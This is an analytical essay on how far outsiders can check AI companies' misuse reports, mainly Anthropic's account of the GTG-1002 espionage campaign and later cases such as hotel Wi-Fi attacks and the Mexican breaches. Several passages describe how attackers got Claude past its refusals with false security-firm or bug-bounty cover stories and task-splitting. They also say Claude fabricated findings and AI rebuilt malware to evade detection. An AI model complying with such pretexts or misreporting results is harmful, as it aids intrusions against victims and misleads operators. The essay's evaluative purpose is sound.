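# Can outsiders verify AI companies' reports of malicious use of their models?

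## What the reports claim and what it would take to check them

A misuse report is an AI company's public account of people it caught using its models for harm and what it did about them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish such reports. Anthropic issued three in 2025. Its next, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), describes cases of espionage, surveillance, fraud, propaganda and attempted biological misuse. The companies write these reports from their usage logs, which record prompts, model outputs, tool calls and account data. Outsiders normally cannot see the logs, so they can check a report only where the events left traces elsewhere or the company chooses to show its evidence.

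### The GTG-1002 report

The best-known case is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025. Anthropic wrote that in mid-September it had detected an espionage operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's internal label for actors it sees abusing AI. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities.

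The claim that drew most attention was that the humans did very little. According to Anthropic, the operators built a software framework around Claude Code, the company's tool for letting Claude write and run code by itself. Once a person entered a target, the framework split the job into small technical tasks that each looked harmless alone, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported back. People decided whether to go on to the break-in, approved the use of stolen credentials and chose which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

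Anthropic reported that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This figure is the autonomy share, the fraction of an operation's work that the AI reportedly did without a human directing each step. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, offering credentials that did not work or presenting public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic's web summary under the same title (2025) first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

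Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities, gave Congress more details under oath on 17 December 2025. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham said the detection came within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Graham also gave a "preliminary estimate" that one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team, and said the attackers had used no fundamentally new techniques.

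### Five claims, and who could settle them

A report like this contains at least five claims, and different people hold the evidence for each, but readers tend to accept or reject the report as a whole.

| Claim | What Anthropic stated | What would settle it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Someone used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations | Usage logs, matched with traces of the same attacks in the targets' networks | Anthropic; the targets |
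| Attribution | A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | Account and infrastructure data compared with earlier operations; intelligence on who gave the orders | Anthropic; security firms; governments |
| AI's role | Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work | Complete usage logs, and a record of the work people did outside Claude | Anthropic; the attackers |
| Harm | A handful of intrusions succeeded and the group took data | Forensic findings from the breached organisations | The victims and whoever helped them investigate |
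| Disruption | Anthropic banned the accounts and disrupted the campaign | Account records, and signs that the intruders lost their access and did not carry on by other means | Anthropic; the victims; other AI companies |

The claims easily lose precision when they are repeated. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had claimed about 30 attempts and a handful of successes. Anthropic named none of the targets. Graham described them to Congress as "foreign governments and global companies", and a congressman at the same hearing called the campaign an attack "against our country".

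Evidence that confirms one claim in a report may not confirm another. A target that searched its network records might find the intruders' traffic and so confirm the activity, but at most the speed of the requests would hint at whether a person or a model had composed them. Anthropic's logs show only what passed through Claude. They omit the building of the framework, which Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described to CyberScoop as the hardest part of the system and the most dependent on human labour.

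Disruption is hard to establish. Anthropic wrote that, on the evidence it had, the group had probably handed over its access to some victims' systems to other teams for longer-term use. If so, banning the accounts ended the group's use of Claude but left the intruders in those systems until the victims removed them.

### What the security trade expects

Security firms and government agencies have published accounts of hacking groups for many years and have worked out what a good one contains. In SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, written within a day of the report, Mike Bell, the founder of a security firm, said that a claim of this size would usually be expected to come with technical indicators that researchers can analyse, statements from affected organisations, government confirmation and validation by third parties. Bell added that their absence at the start did not make the claims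 false. Besides this outside corroboration, other norms govern what a report itself should contain.

The most concrete way for a company to make its report checkable is to supply indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack such as an internet address, a domain name or the digital fingerprint of a file. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), published by the body that writes the internet's technical standards, explains that anyone who receives an indicator can block it. They can also search old records for it and so discover a past break-in, if the records still exist. Any organisation with good records might therefore be able to help check a company's report. The lists can be short, as when British officials and industry circulated nine file fingerprints and email subject lines, five internet addresses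 and seven domain names for the state-sponsored group APT33.

Paine and colleagues make clear that indicators have limits. An attacker can change a file's fingerprint with a trivial edit, while new addresses and domains take somewhat more effort to obtain. An indicator without context (which group used it, when, for what) is of little use. In the GTG-1002 case, file fingerprints would have helped very little, because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use. Addresses and domains would have helped more, but Anthropic published none. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly.

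That choice is within the norms of the trade, which has a labelling scheme for restricted sharing called the Traffic Light Protocol. Its labels range from information anyone may pass on to information that must stay with the people in the original exchange. Restricted sharing can protect victims and avoid telling attackers what the defenders know. It also means the recipients may be able to check a claim, but the public learns nothing unless one of them publishes what it found.

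Reports are also expected to use a shared vocabulary. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue called ATT&CK that numbers each known attack technique, so that defenders can compare one campaign with another and with their own defences. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes GTG-1002 in these terms. Nearly every line of the entry cites the same source, and the wording closely follows Anthropic's, so the entry does not corroborate Anthropic's account.

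The fullest guidance on stating confidence and separating what an analyst saw from what the analyst concluded is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. It distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is so, and the standards tie words to numbers, defining "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent. Confidence concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. Analysts must explain the basis for both, identify their assumptions, consider other explanations, and mention possible deception or bias in their sources. However, National Intelligence University's *Reinforce, Refine, Replace, or Do Nothing?* concludes that years of revised guidance have failed to define confidence levels unequivocally, so readers can learn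 less from even an intelligence agency's "high confidence" than the phrase suggests.

These rules bind only government analysts, though experts at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) agreed that the underlying concepts also apply to private firms. The GTG-1002 report follows those concepts unevenly. For example, Anthropic wrote that the tempo of the operation "proves" the use of an autonomous model, but it observed only the request rate and inferred from it that nobody was directing the operation. That inference may be reasonable, but ordinary scripts also send requests faster than people can type.

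Security firms also have commercial interests and withhold evidence, so it would be unfair to single out Anthropic for either. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a conference paper on how the trade describes hacking groups, notes that firms often sell their reports in six-figure subscriptions, and that how they characterise a group varies with the research team's visibility, position and incentives. The paper also criticises a "counterproductive obsession with attribution", fed partly by customers who want someone to blame. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* presents the firm's method for identifying attackers alongside the product through which it delivers the results. Anthropic does differ to some degree in how far outsiders can check its evidence. Malicious software and the servers behind it often leave copies or traces with several parties, so a rival firm can examine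 them and disagree, whereas conversations with Claude are held in one company's logs.

### The evidence for China

In its full report, Anthropic stated Chinese state sponsorship as fact, without giving a confidence level or reasons. The web summary added "high confidence", again without reasons. The reasons came out first in Klein's interview with CyberScoop and then in Graham's prepared statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

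These are the sort of reasons that investigators normally give. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, government investigators examine an attacker's methods, malicious software, infrastructure and likely intent, and check these against a variety of sources. Zeltser's *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* gives a similar list and adds the choice of victims and traces of personal identity. Two of the usual signals are weak here, because the tools were widely available and skill no longer points to a state as it once did. Anthropic itself wrote in its 2026 report that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

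The infrastructure is probably the best remaining evidence. Graham cited technical evidence from the network the operators used to hide their location and reach their Claude accounts, and said they controlled that network. Klein described overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups. An impostor would have needed to get into such a network or copy features of it that few people know. That is possible, and groups do sometimes share or rent infrastructure, but it takes effort. Outsiders who had the network's addresses could check the claimed overlap in infrastructure against their own records of earlier operations, but only Anthropic's partners are in a position to do so.

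Both men also cited the targets. Klein said they matched what the goals of China's Ministry of State Security would have been, and Graham said they aligned with known Chinese targets. But anyone can attack the organisations that China is known to attack, and many intelligence services are interested in technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and foreign governments. With a list of the 30 names, outside specialists could judge how distinctive the selection was, which they can't do from the sectors alone.

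Another piece of evidence is the operators' schedule. Klein said they worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on one Chinese holiday; Graham added that they took lunch breaks. This is the easiest evidence to fake, since it requires only logging in at the right times. Even a genuine schedule would be ambiguous, because China shares a time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. The schedule also has to be inferred from the humans' inputs, which were few by Anthropic's account, perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign.

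The holiday is the only detail that an outsider can partly test. Anthropic dates the confirmed attacks and the bans to between roughly the start and the end of September 2025, but China's official calendar had no public holiday between 2 June and 1 October that year. There may be a simple explanation. The logs could reach back before the first confirmed attack, some accounts could have stayed active into October, or Klein could have meant a minor observance. If Anthropic had named the day and given the hours of activity around it, anyone could have checked.

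The signals are stronger evidence together than any one of them is alone, and Klein said there was further evidence that Anthropic could not disclose. But the signals bear on different questions. Office hours can suggest where the operators work but not who pays them, since a contractor or a criminal group in the same city would keep the same hours. Showing that the operators were sponsored by the Chinese state, and not just located in China, requires evidence from the infrastructure, the targets or secret intelligence, and governments hold most of that intelligence.

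Neither Anthropic's report nor Graham's statement on attribution discussed a competing explanation. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group has private models available and that using Claude made detection much more likely. Saade suggested that the hackers had wanted to be seen, and did not conclude that Anthropic had the wrong culprit. But the choice of Claude would also fit someone who wanted China blamed, and nothing Anthropic has published rules that out.

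Government silence would not count against the attribution either, because states treat public attribution as a strategic choice and often decline to make one, whatever they know (Kuehn, 2023). Readers can still compare how firmly others, and Anthropic itself, have stated the claim since. MITRE ATT&CK lists a "likely China nexus". In September 2026 Anthropic called the case "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", a weaker phrase than the "high confidence" of ten months before. The new wording may not reflect a change in its confidence. Readers would not have to guess if Anthropic had done what ODNI asks of analysts, which is to state whether a judgement has changed since they last published it, and why.

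## The case that outsiders cannot check the claims

The sceptics argued that Anthropic had published too little about the GTG-1002 campaign for anyone else to judge its account, and some added that the company stood to gain from alarming people. Most did not claim that Anthropic had invented the campaign.

### Missing evidence

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained the day after publication that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, and said existing tools already detect the techniques it described. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop. The Stack, a technology news site, collected similar reactions and pointed out that Anthropic had not named any of the open-source tools the group used. An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn complained that the report did not explain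 how defenders could spot an AI agent in their networks.

In a report published five weeks earlier, the security firm Volexity had also concluded that a group with suspected links to China was using language models. Volexity published indicators that others could check, but it had to infer the use of AI from the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns, and it conceded that no single piece of evidence could settle the matter. Anthropic could watch the AI at work but published no such indicators.

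Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cyber defence agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked for a different kind of evidence, namely prompts, code samples and failures. Easterly wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had actually sped up, which ones standard tools could have done anyway, where the model had made things up, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the results were.

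Klein's reply that partners had privately received indicators partly answers Beaumont's complaint, but not Easterly's, because indicators cannot show how often a person had to correct Claude. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the prompts, since wording that got past Claude's safeguards once might work for another attacker. It could have published numbers with much less risk, such as how many sessions it examined, how many messages the operators typed, and what share of the credentials Claude listed as stolen actually worked.

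Anthropic's next report, in September 2026, did include snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes an X user who still complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified".

### What the 80 to 90 percent measures

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but its accounts differ on what that work includes. The full report says Claude did 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" and people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Those shares add up to 100 percent only if all the work was tactical. The web summary says Claude did 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". The American senators Hassan and Ernst then wrote in a letter that the AI had executed that share of the operation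 "without any human involvement", although Anthropic reported that people reviewed Claude's findings and approved its next steps.

In the full report, Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at the figure, beyond citing the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. But the report includes two examples with times, which allow a rough check. One is the sequence, ending in a break-in, on which Claude spent one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours logging into a database with stolen credentials, copying the contents and sorting them by their value as intelligence, while the person spent five to twenty minutes on the work.

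The human share of the time is the person's minutes divided by the total minutes. The lowest possible share pairs the longest run with the quickest review, which gives 2 ÷ (2 + 240), or 0.8 percent, for the break-in and 5 ÷ (5 + 360), or 1.4 percent, for the database. The highest pairs the shortest run with the longest review, which gives 10 ÷ (10 + 60) for the break-in and 20 ÷ (20 + 120) for the database, both 14 percent. If longer runs needed longer reviews, as seems likely, the human share was about 3 to 5 percent in both examples.

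So by the clock, Claude did more than Anthropic claimed. Either Anthropic counted something other than time, or the two examples are not typical. Other ways of counting give quite different answers:

| What one counts | Human share | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the two examples | About 1 to 14 percent | As above |
| Actions listed in the two examples | 12.5 and 18 percent | 2 of 16 actions; 2 of 11 |
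| Labour replaced | About 10 percent | One operator did the work of ten people, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Time, if one developer spent four weeks on the framework | About 37 percent | 175 of 475 hours |
| Time, if three developers did | About 62 percent | 495 of 795 hours |

The last two rows are illustrative, because Anthropic has not said how long the attackers took to build the framework that ran Claude. They are calculated as if all 30 targets went through both examples at full length, which gives Claude 300 hours and the operators 15. This overstates Claude's hours, since only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

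The second and third rows fall within Anthropic's stated range, but nothing shows that the company used either measure. None of these measures is simply wrong. An hour that Claude spends waiting for a scan to finish is hardly equivalent to an hour of an engineer's time. But the human share ranges from 1 percent to more than 60 percent depending on the measure, and Anthropic has not disclosed which one it used.

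The attackers could reuse the framework, so it makes sense to leave it out when asking how much attention each new target needed. It has to be included when asking how much skilled labour a group needs before it can attack anyone in this way. Anthropic concluded that less experienced and less well-resourced groups could now potentially mount attacks like this. The autonomy share does not support that conclusion if it omits the framework, which Klein called the hardest part and the most dependent on people.

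Anthropic also says that Claude's mistakes required "careful validation of all claimed results", but in the examples the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing several hours' work, which is not long for careful validation. They may have done some of the checking elsewhere, for example by trying a stolen password themselves. Anthropic's logs would not show that, and the human share of the work would then be higher than the review times suggest.

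The speed of the requests does not confirm the 80 to 90 percent figure. When Anthropic corrected the peak rate in its web summary, the claimed speed fell by a factor of hundreds or more. The edit note on the page mentions no revision to the 80 to 90 percent, even though tempo was part of the evidence for it. This probably has an innocent explanation, since the full report gives the lower rate and the mistake may have been made only in the summary. But the lower rate is much less striking. At three requests a second, 5,000 requests take less than half an hour.

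Anthropic's defenders can fairly answer that the exact percentage matters less than the change it describes. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and that its importance lay in how far one operator could scale up. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks "trivial and not scary" but thought it alarming that an AI had largely coordinated them. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account plausible but probably overstated, and still saw cause for concern.

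That is a reasonable position for someone deciding whether to prepare for such attacks. But it moves the argument from the autonomy share to uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieved with AI than they would have without it. Anthropic's evidence on uplift is the estimate that the work would have taken about ten people without AI, and outsiders cannot check that either.

### Whether the models could have done it

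Some security experts doubted that Claude could do what Anthropic described. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Tentler asked why attackers got what they wanted 90 percent of the time while everyone else got flattery, refusals and hallucinations. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that linking complex phases of an attack remained difficult without a person checking the results. Mitrokotsa thought that existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient.

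Some evidence against this view already existed in November 2025. As CyberScoop noted, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier that year and used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Anthropic's account also partly answers Tentler, since it describes attackers who had a framework that ordinary users lacked and a cover story that got them around refusals. However, Anthropic did not publish the prompts, so outsiders could not repeat the trick as the attackers had performed it.

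Tests by a public body have since weakened the objection a good deal, and it is no longer plausible to say that language models cannot carry an attack through many stages by themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimated that human experts would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By May, a Claude Mythos Preview model had also completed the institute's other simulated network, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

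Yet these results concern a model from spring 2026, and the attacks took place in September 2025. Help Net Security also cited a finding by METR, a non-profit that measures AI performance on software tasks, that AI's software engineering ability had been doubling roughly every 4.2 months. If hacking ability followed the same trend, the best models in September 2025 could handle tasks only about a third as long as the best models could the following April. However, the GTG-1002 operators did not need a model that could manage 32 steps alone, because their framework divided up the work and people approved each move to the next major stage.

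The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the model, whereas real organisations usually do. The tests measured what a model can do, but part of Tentler's complaint was about what it will agree to do. The tests make Anthropic's account more believable, but they cannot show how much Claude did in this campaign.

### Motive

The accusation that Anthropic frightens people for its own benefit predates the company's GTG-1002 espionage report. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means using regulation to shut out competitors. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) records that Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and blamed the company for a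 "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. The GTG-1002 report came out a month later, so Sacks cannot have been judging its evidence.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did criticize the report. Senator Chris Murphy had responded to it by writing that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority at once, as quoted in Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). LeCun told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". According to The Stack, LeCun said Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, regulated out of existence.

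Others saw a simpler commercial motive. Daniel Card, a security professional, called the announcement "a marketing stunt". In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, Jones (2025) observed that the hackers' choice of Claude over a Chinese model such as DeepSeek advertised Anthropic's lead. In the report, Anthropic also advised security teams to try using AI for defence, which Anthropic sells.

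More money was at stake when Anthropic published its next misuse report in September 2026, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Two days earlier, one of its researchers had resigned with a warning about its conduct. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written the week after the report, that the company was leading the AI race while asking for it to slow down. A report that shows a company catching spies and stopping dangerous biological work could reassure investors as well as inform the public. However, the timing does not establish that Anthropic published the report to reassure investors, because it had been issuing such reports since March 2025.

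Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has answered the charge of regulatory capture several times, mostly by pointing to what the company has asked for. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) notes that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, exempts any firm with annual revenue below $500 million. It adds that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". When Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Amodei replied on X that the company tries to design rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller rivals, including those that release open models.

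Sacks was not persuaded. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies in September that they were free to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he preferred product liability to a system of approvals. At the end of November, Amodei proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called this regulatory capture too, because it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

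People can argue about this from public documents, and Amodei has a fair point about SB 53. The exemption answers LeCun less well, because it would not cover a large company that releases open models, as Meta had done. But even if Sacks and LeCun are right about the policies, the espionage report could still be accurate. The incident is also awkward evidence for a campaign against open models, because the attackers used a closed one. Such a campaign could best use it to argue that only the owner of a closed model could have noticed the attackers and shut them out.

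Some of what Anthropic disclosed was against its interests. It admitted that the attackers' cover story had fooled Claude and that Claude had fabricated findings, which could put off customers who rely on its accuracy. Klein's remarks to CyberScoop about the human labour behind the framework made the attack sound less autonomous than the report had. A company interested only in exaggeration would probably have left these things out. But the admissions should not count for too much, because a story in which foreign spies chose Claude is flattering as well as embarrassing, and outsiders cannot check the admissions either.

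A company that benefits from alarming reports has a reason to publish true and exaggerated ones alike, so readers cannot judge a report's accuracy from the company's motive. But knowing the motive helps them see which claims need the most care. Anthropic alone decided which cases to publish, what to count towards the 80 to 90 percent, and whether to call the attack a first, and bias could affect those choices without anyone stating a falsehood. Inventing the whole campaign would have been far riskier, because the organisations and authorities that Anthropic says it notified could have contradicted it, and because Logan Graham later repeated the main claims to Congress under oath.

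A record of overstatement is better grounds for doubt than motive alone, and The Stack cited one example. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model appeared to have made up both the flaw and the fix. Heelan could check the claim because Clinton's post showed enough of the model's work.

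The accusers also have interests. LeCun worked for a competitor, and Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of whether Sacks was being hypocritical, given that he and others on the White House's AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley technology interests. These interests are a reason to check the accusers' claims about Anthropic's policies, but they don't refute those claims either.

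## The case that many claims can be checked in part

The sceptics were mostly judging one report, on GTG-1002, a case that is unusually hard to check. Outsiders have had more evidence in several later cases, and in one they found it themselves.

### Traces that anyone can look up

Anthropic's September 2026 report lists indicators for several cases. For hackers Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group, they cover where the stolen data went, the Telegram groups involved and the addresses the attackers connected from. For a China-based studio that ran deceptive dating apps, they include web domains, a proxy server, two app packages and ten brand names. Anthropic gave some further details, such as the identities of the app publishers, only to Apple and Google.

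With that list, a researcher could install one of the apps, watch which servers it contacts and try to work out whether the people in it are real. This might confirm that the apps share an operator and use bots. It would not show that Claude wrote the messages, or that more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, because those counts come from Anthropic's logs. As of early December 2026, no outside researcher appears to have published a test of any of the report's indicators.

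Influence operations leave more public evidence because they have to put their material where people will see it. Anthropic reported that LKM Company, a French advertising agency, had used Claude to write and rewrite stories for about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic named a sample of the sites and published a technical identifier that tied the network to one account. It also reported that on 11 September 2025 the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anyone who found those articles and their timestamps would have good evidence, without seeing Claude's logs, that a single operator was behind the supposedly independent newsrooms.

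Readers can also question how Anthropic interpreted the material. Anthropic described a "heavy focus" on Congo, citing 318 articles, and suspected that customers with a stake in the conflict had paid for some of the work. But the network published at least 8,913 articles, so those about Congo made up less than 4 percent. Anthropic had other grounds for its suspicion, including that most of the network's early fake followers had ties to Congo. It acknowledged that it could not confirm who the customers were.

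Anthropic reproduced a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, and reported that it exactly matched text Claude had generated. Outsiders can check that Sputnik Africa published the post, but only Anthropic can confirm that Claude generated the text first.

Outsiders may be able to judge an operation's reach about as well as Anthropic can. The company acknowledges that it can no longer see an operation once the operation goes live, and that it then relies on public posts, press reports and data from other platforms. In a Malaysian case, the operators' own dashboard showed engagement in the millions for one official's account, and Anthropic wrote that it could not verify the figures.

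### The hotel Wi-Fi attacks

A second source has its own evidence on one espionage case in the September report. Anthropic described a Russian operation, GTG-20006, and called its attribution "consistent with public reporting" that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Six weeks earlier, Microsoft (2026) had published a long account of a campaign it called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic wrote that this account covered the methods used in its case.

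In both accounts, the attackers tampered with hotel Wi-Fi so that guests who connected reached servers the attackers controlled. There the guests met fake software updates, or instructions for repairing an invented fault, which installed spyware. The two accounts share some quite specific details:

| Detail | Microsoft, July 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Still under investigation; possibly services shared by many venues | At least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, through compromised administrator credentials |
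| Disguise | Spyware installed as "Cloud Sync Service" | Malware called CloudSyncSvc |
| Effect on defences | Password stealer blocks updates to Microsoft's antivirus software | Malware freezes the computer's security updates |
| Access to email | Victims enter a code that signs the attacker in; attackers register devices on the victim's system | The same, with AI automating the registration |
| Use of AI | "A significant portion" of operations; no model named | AI at every stage, with Claude used to alter malware that security products had detected |

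Microsoft could see most of this without Anthropic's logs, because its antivirus software detected the malware and it runs the email and login services that the attackers were trying to enter. It published four domains, six internet addresses and two file fingerprints, with the date it first saw each, and wrote searches that customers can run on their own records. This is strong evidence that the hotel attacks happened.

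The two accounts are not fully independent, however. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, and Anthropic could read Microsoft's account before publishing its own. According to Microsoft, the security firm ReliaQuest had also publicly reported part of the campaign on 23 July. Four days later, ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) relayed researchers' findings that the attackers had struck in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia. Anthropic's main addition to the hotel story was the breach of the Wi-Fi companies, which those companies could confirm or deny.

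The attribution to Russia rests more on Microsoft's evidence than on Anthropic's. Microsoft said the hackers' techniques and choice of victims resembled those of an earlier Midnight Blizzard team. Anthropic cited a Russian-speaking operator, methods and targets that fitted Russian espionage, and the public reporting. Because Anthropic relied partly on that reporting, its agreement adds some support, but less than a separate investigation reaching the same conclusion would.

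Microsoft's evidence on AI is weaker. It found detailed comments in the password stealer's code on how particular choices would evade Microsoft's detection, and thought that AI might have helped write the code. This fits Anthropic's account of AI agents that checked whether security products detected the malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. But human programmers write comments too, and Microsoft may have learned about the wider use of AI from the two companies it thanked. Microsoft's account also omits some of the most serious thefts that Anthropic reported, including the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

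Anthropic found an influence operation at Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenary group. The project had already reported that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017, and Anthropic credits it with independently confirming the identities of people in the network. This outside evidence supports the attribution much better than a news outlet repeating Anthropic's conclusion would.

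Government support for a company's claim can be harder to weigh. Anthropic's September report also accused seven Chinese AI companies of covertly harvesting Claude's answers to train their own models. Earlier that week, three American agencies had accused Chinese AI companies of doing this systematically, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds that the agencies named six firms and that Beijing rejected the charge. The agencies may have had their own intelligence, but American AI companies hold the records of the traffic, so the government's case could rest partly on the companies' evidence.

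Google, like Microsoft, can see attacks as well as the use of its own AI models. It reports that it analysed malware that a group called UNC6384 had disguised as software updates, and added the domains, web addresses and file fingerprints to the list it uses to block unsafe sites. Google and Microsoft could therefore compare a suspicious conversation with traces of an attack without asking anyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI depend more on partners for this, sometimes including rival AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), for example, describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model. In such cases, each company holds only part of the evidence but can check part of another's account.

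### Evidence from an attacker's own server

People outside the AI companies obtained conversations between Claude and a user involved in the breaches of Mexican government systems. Claims Journal (2026) reported on 25 February that Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found publicly accessible evidence of the attacks, including long exchanges with Claude, while testing new ways to watch hackers online. The user had told Claude in Spanish that they were looking for security flaws under a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to report them. Claude objected when the user wanted to delete logs, but the user got past its refusals by giving it a detailed playbook. Gambit said 150 gigabytes of data were stolen, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

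Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Outsiders had the conversations, and Anthropic, which had the logs, accepted that the accounts were real. This is much better evidence than the public has for GTG-1002.

The recovered files also made it possible to count prompts and commands. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), the attacker typed 1,088 prompts, which led Claude to run 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. If each prompt and each command counts as one action, the human took 17 percent of the actions (1,088 ÷ (1,088 + 5,317)) and Claude took 83 percent.

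This percentage falls within the 80 to 90 percent that Anthropic gave for GTG-1002, but it doesn't confirm that figure, because Anthropic has not said what it counted. The measure is also crude, since one prompt may be a single word and another a whole playbook. Still, anyone can see what it counts, and anyone with the files could choose a better measure.

Gambit also had Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, examine the material on the attack on a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. One was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, which Claude had revised during the attack. Claude also identified, without being told to look, a server that might lead to the utility's industrial controls, and it tried lists of likely passwords there. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no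 sign that the attacker had reached those controls. Dragos also judged that the AI had made the attack faster but had not introduced new techniques.

Dragos worked from Gambit's files, so it could test Gambit's interpretation but could not independently show where they came from. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes a further examination of data from the attacker's server, including Claude logs.

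Gambit had an interest in a dramatic story, as Anthropic did in November 2025. Gambit published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Some of the supposed victims also disputed the breach. SC Media reported that the tax authority and the electoral institute had dismissed it, and Claims Journal reported a denial from the state of Jalisco. These denials do not settle the matter, since governments have reasons to play down a breach and the electoral institute said only that it had not identified one. Still, the agencies are best placed to say whether the stolen records are genuine and where they came from.

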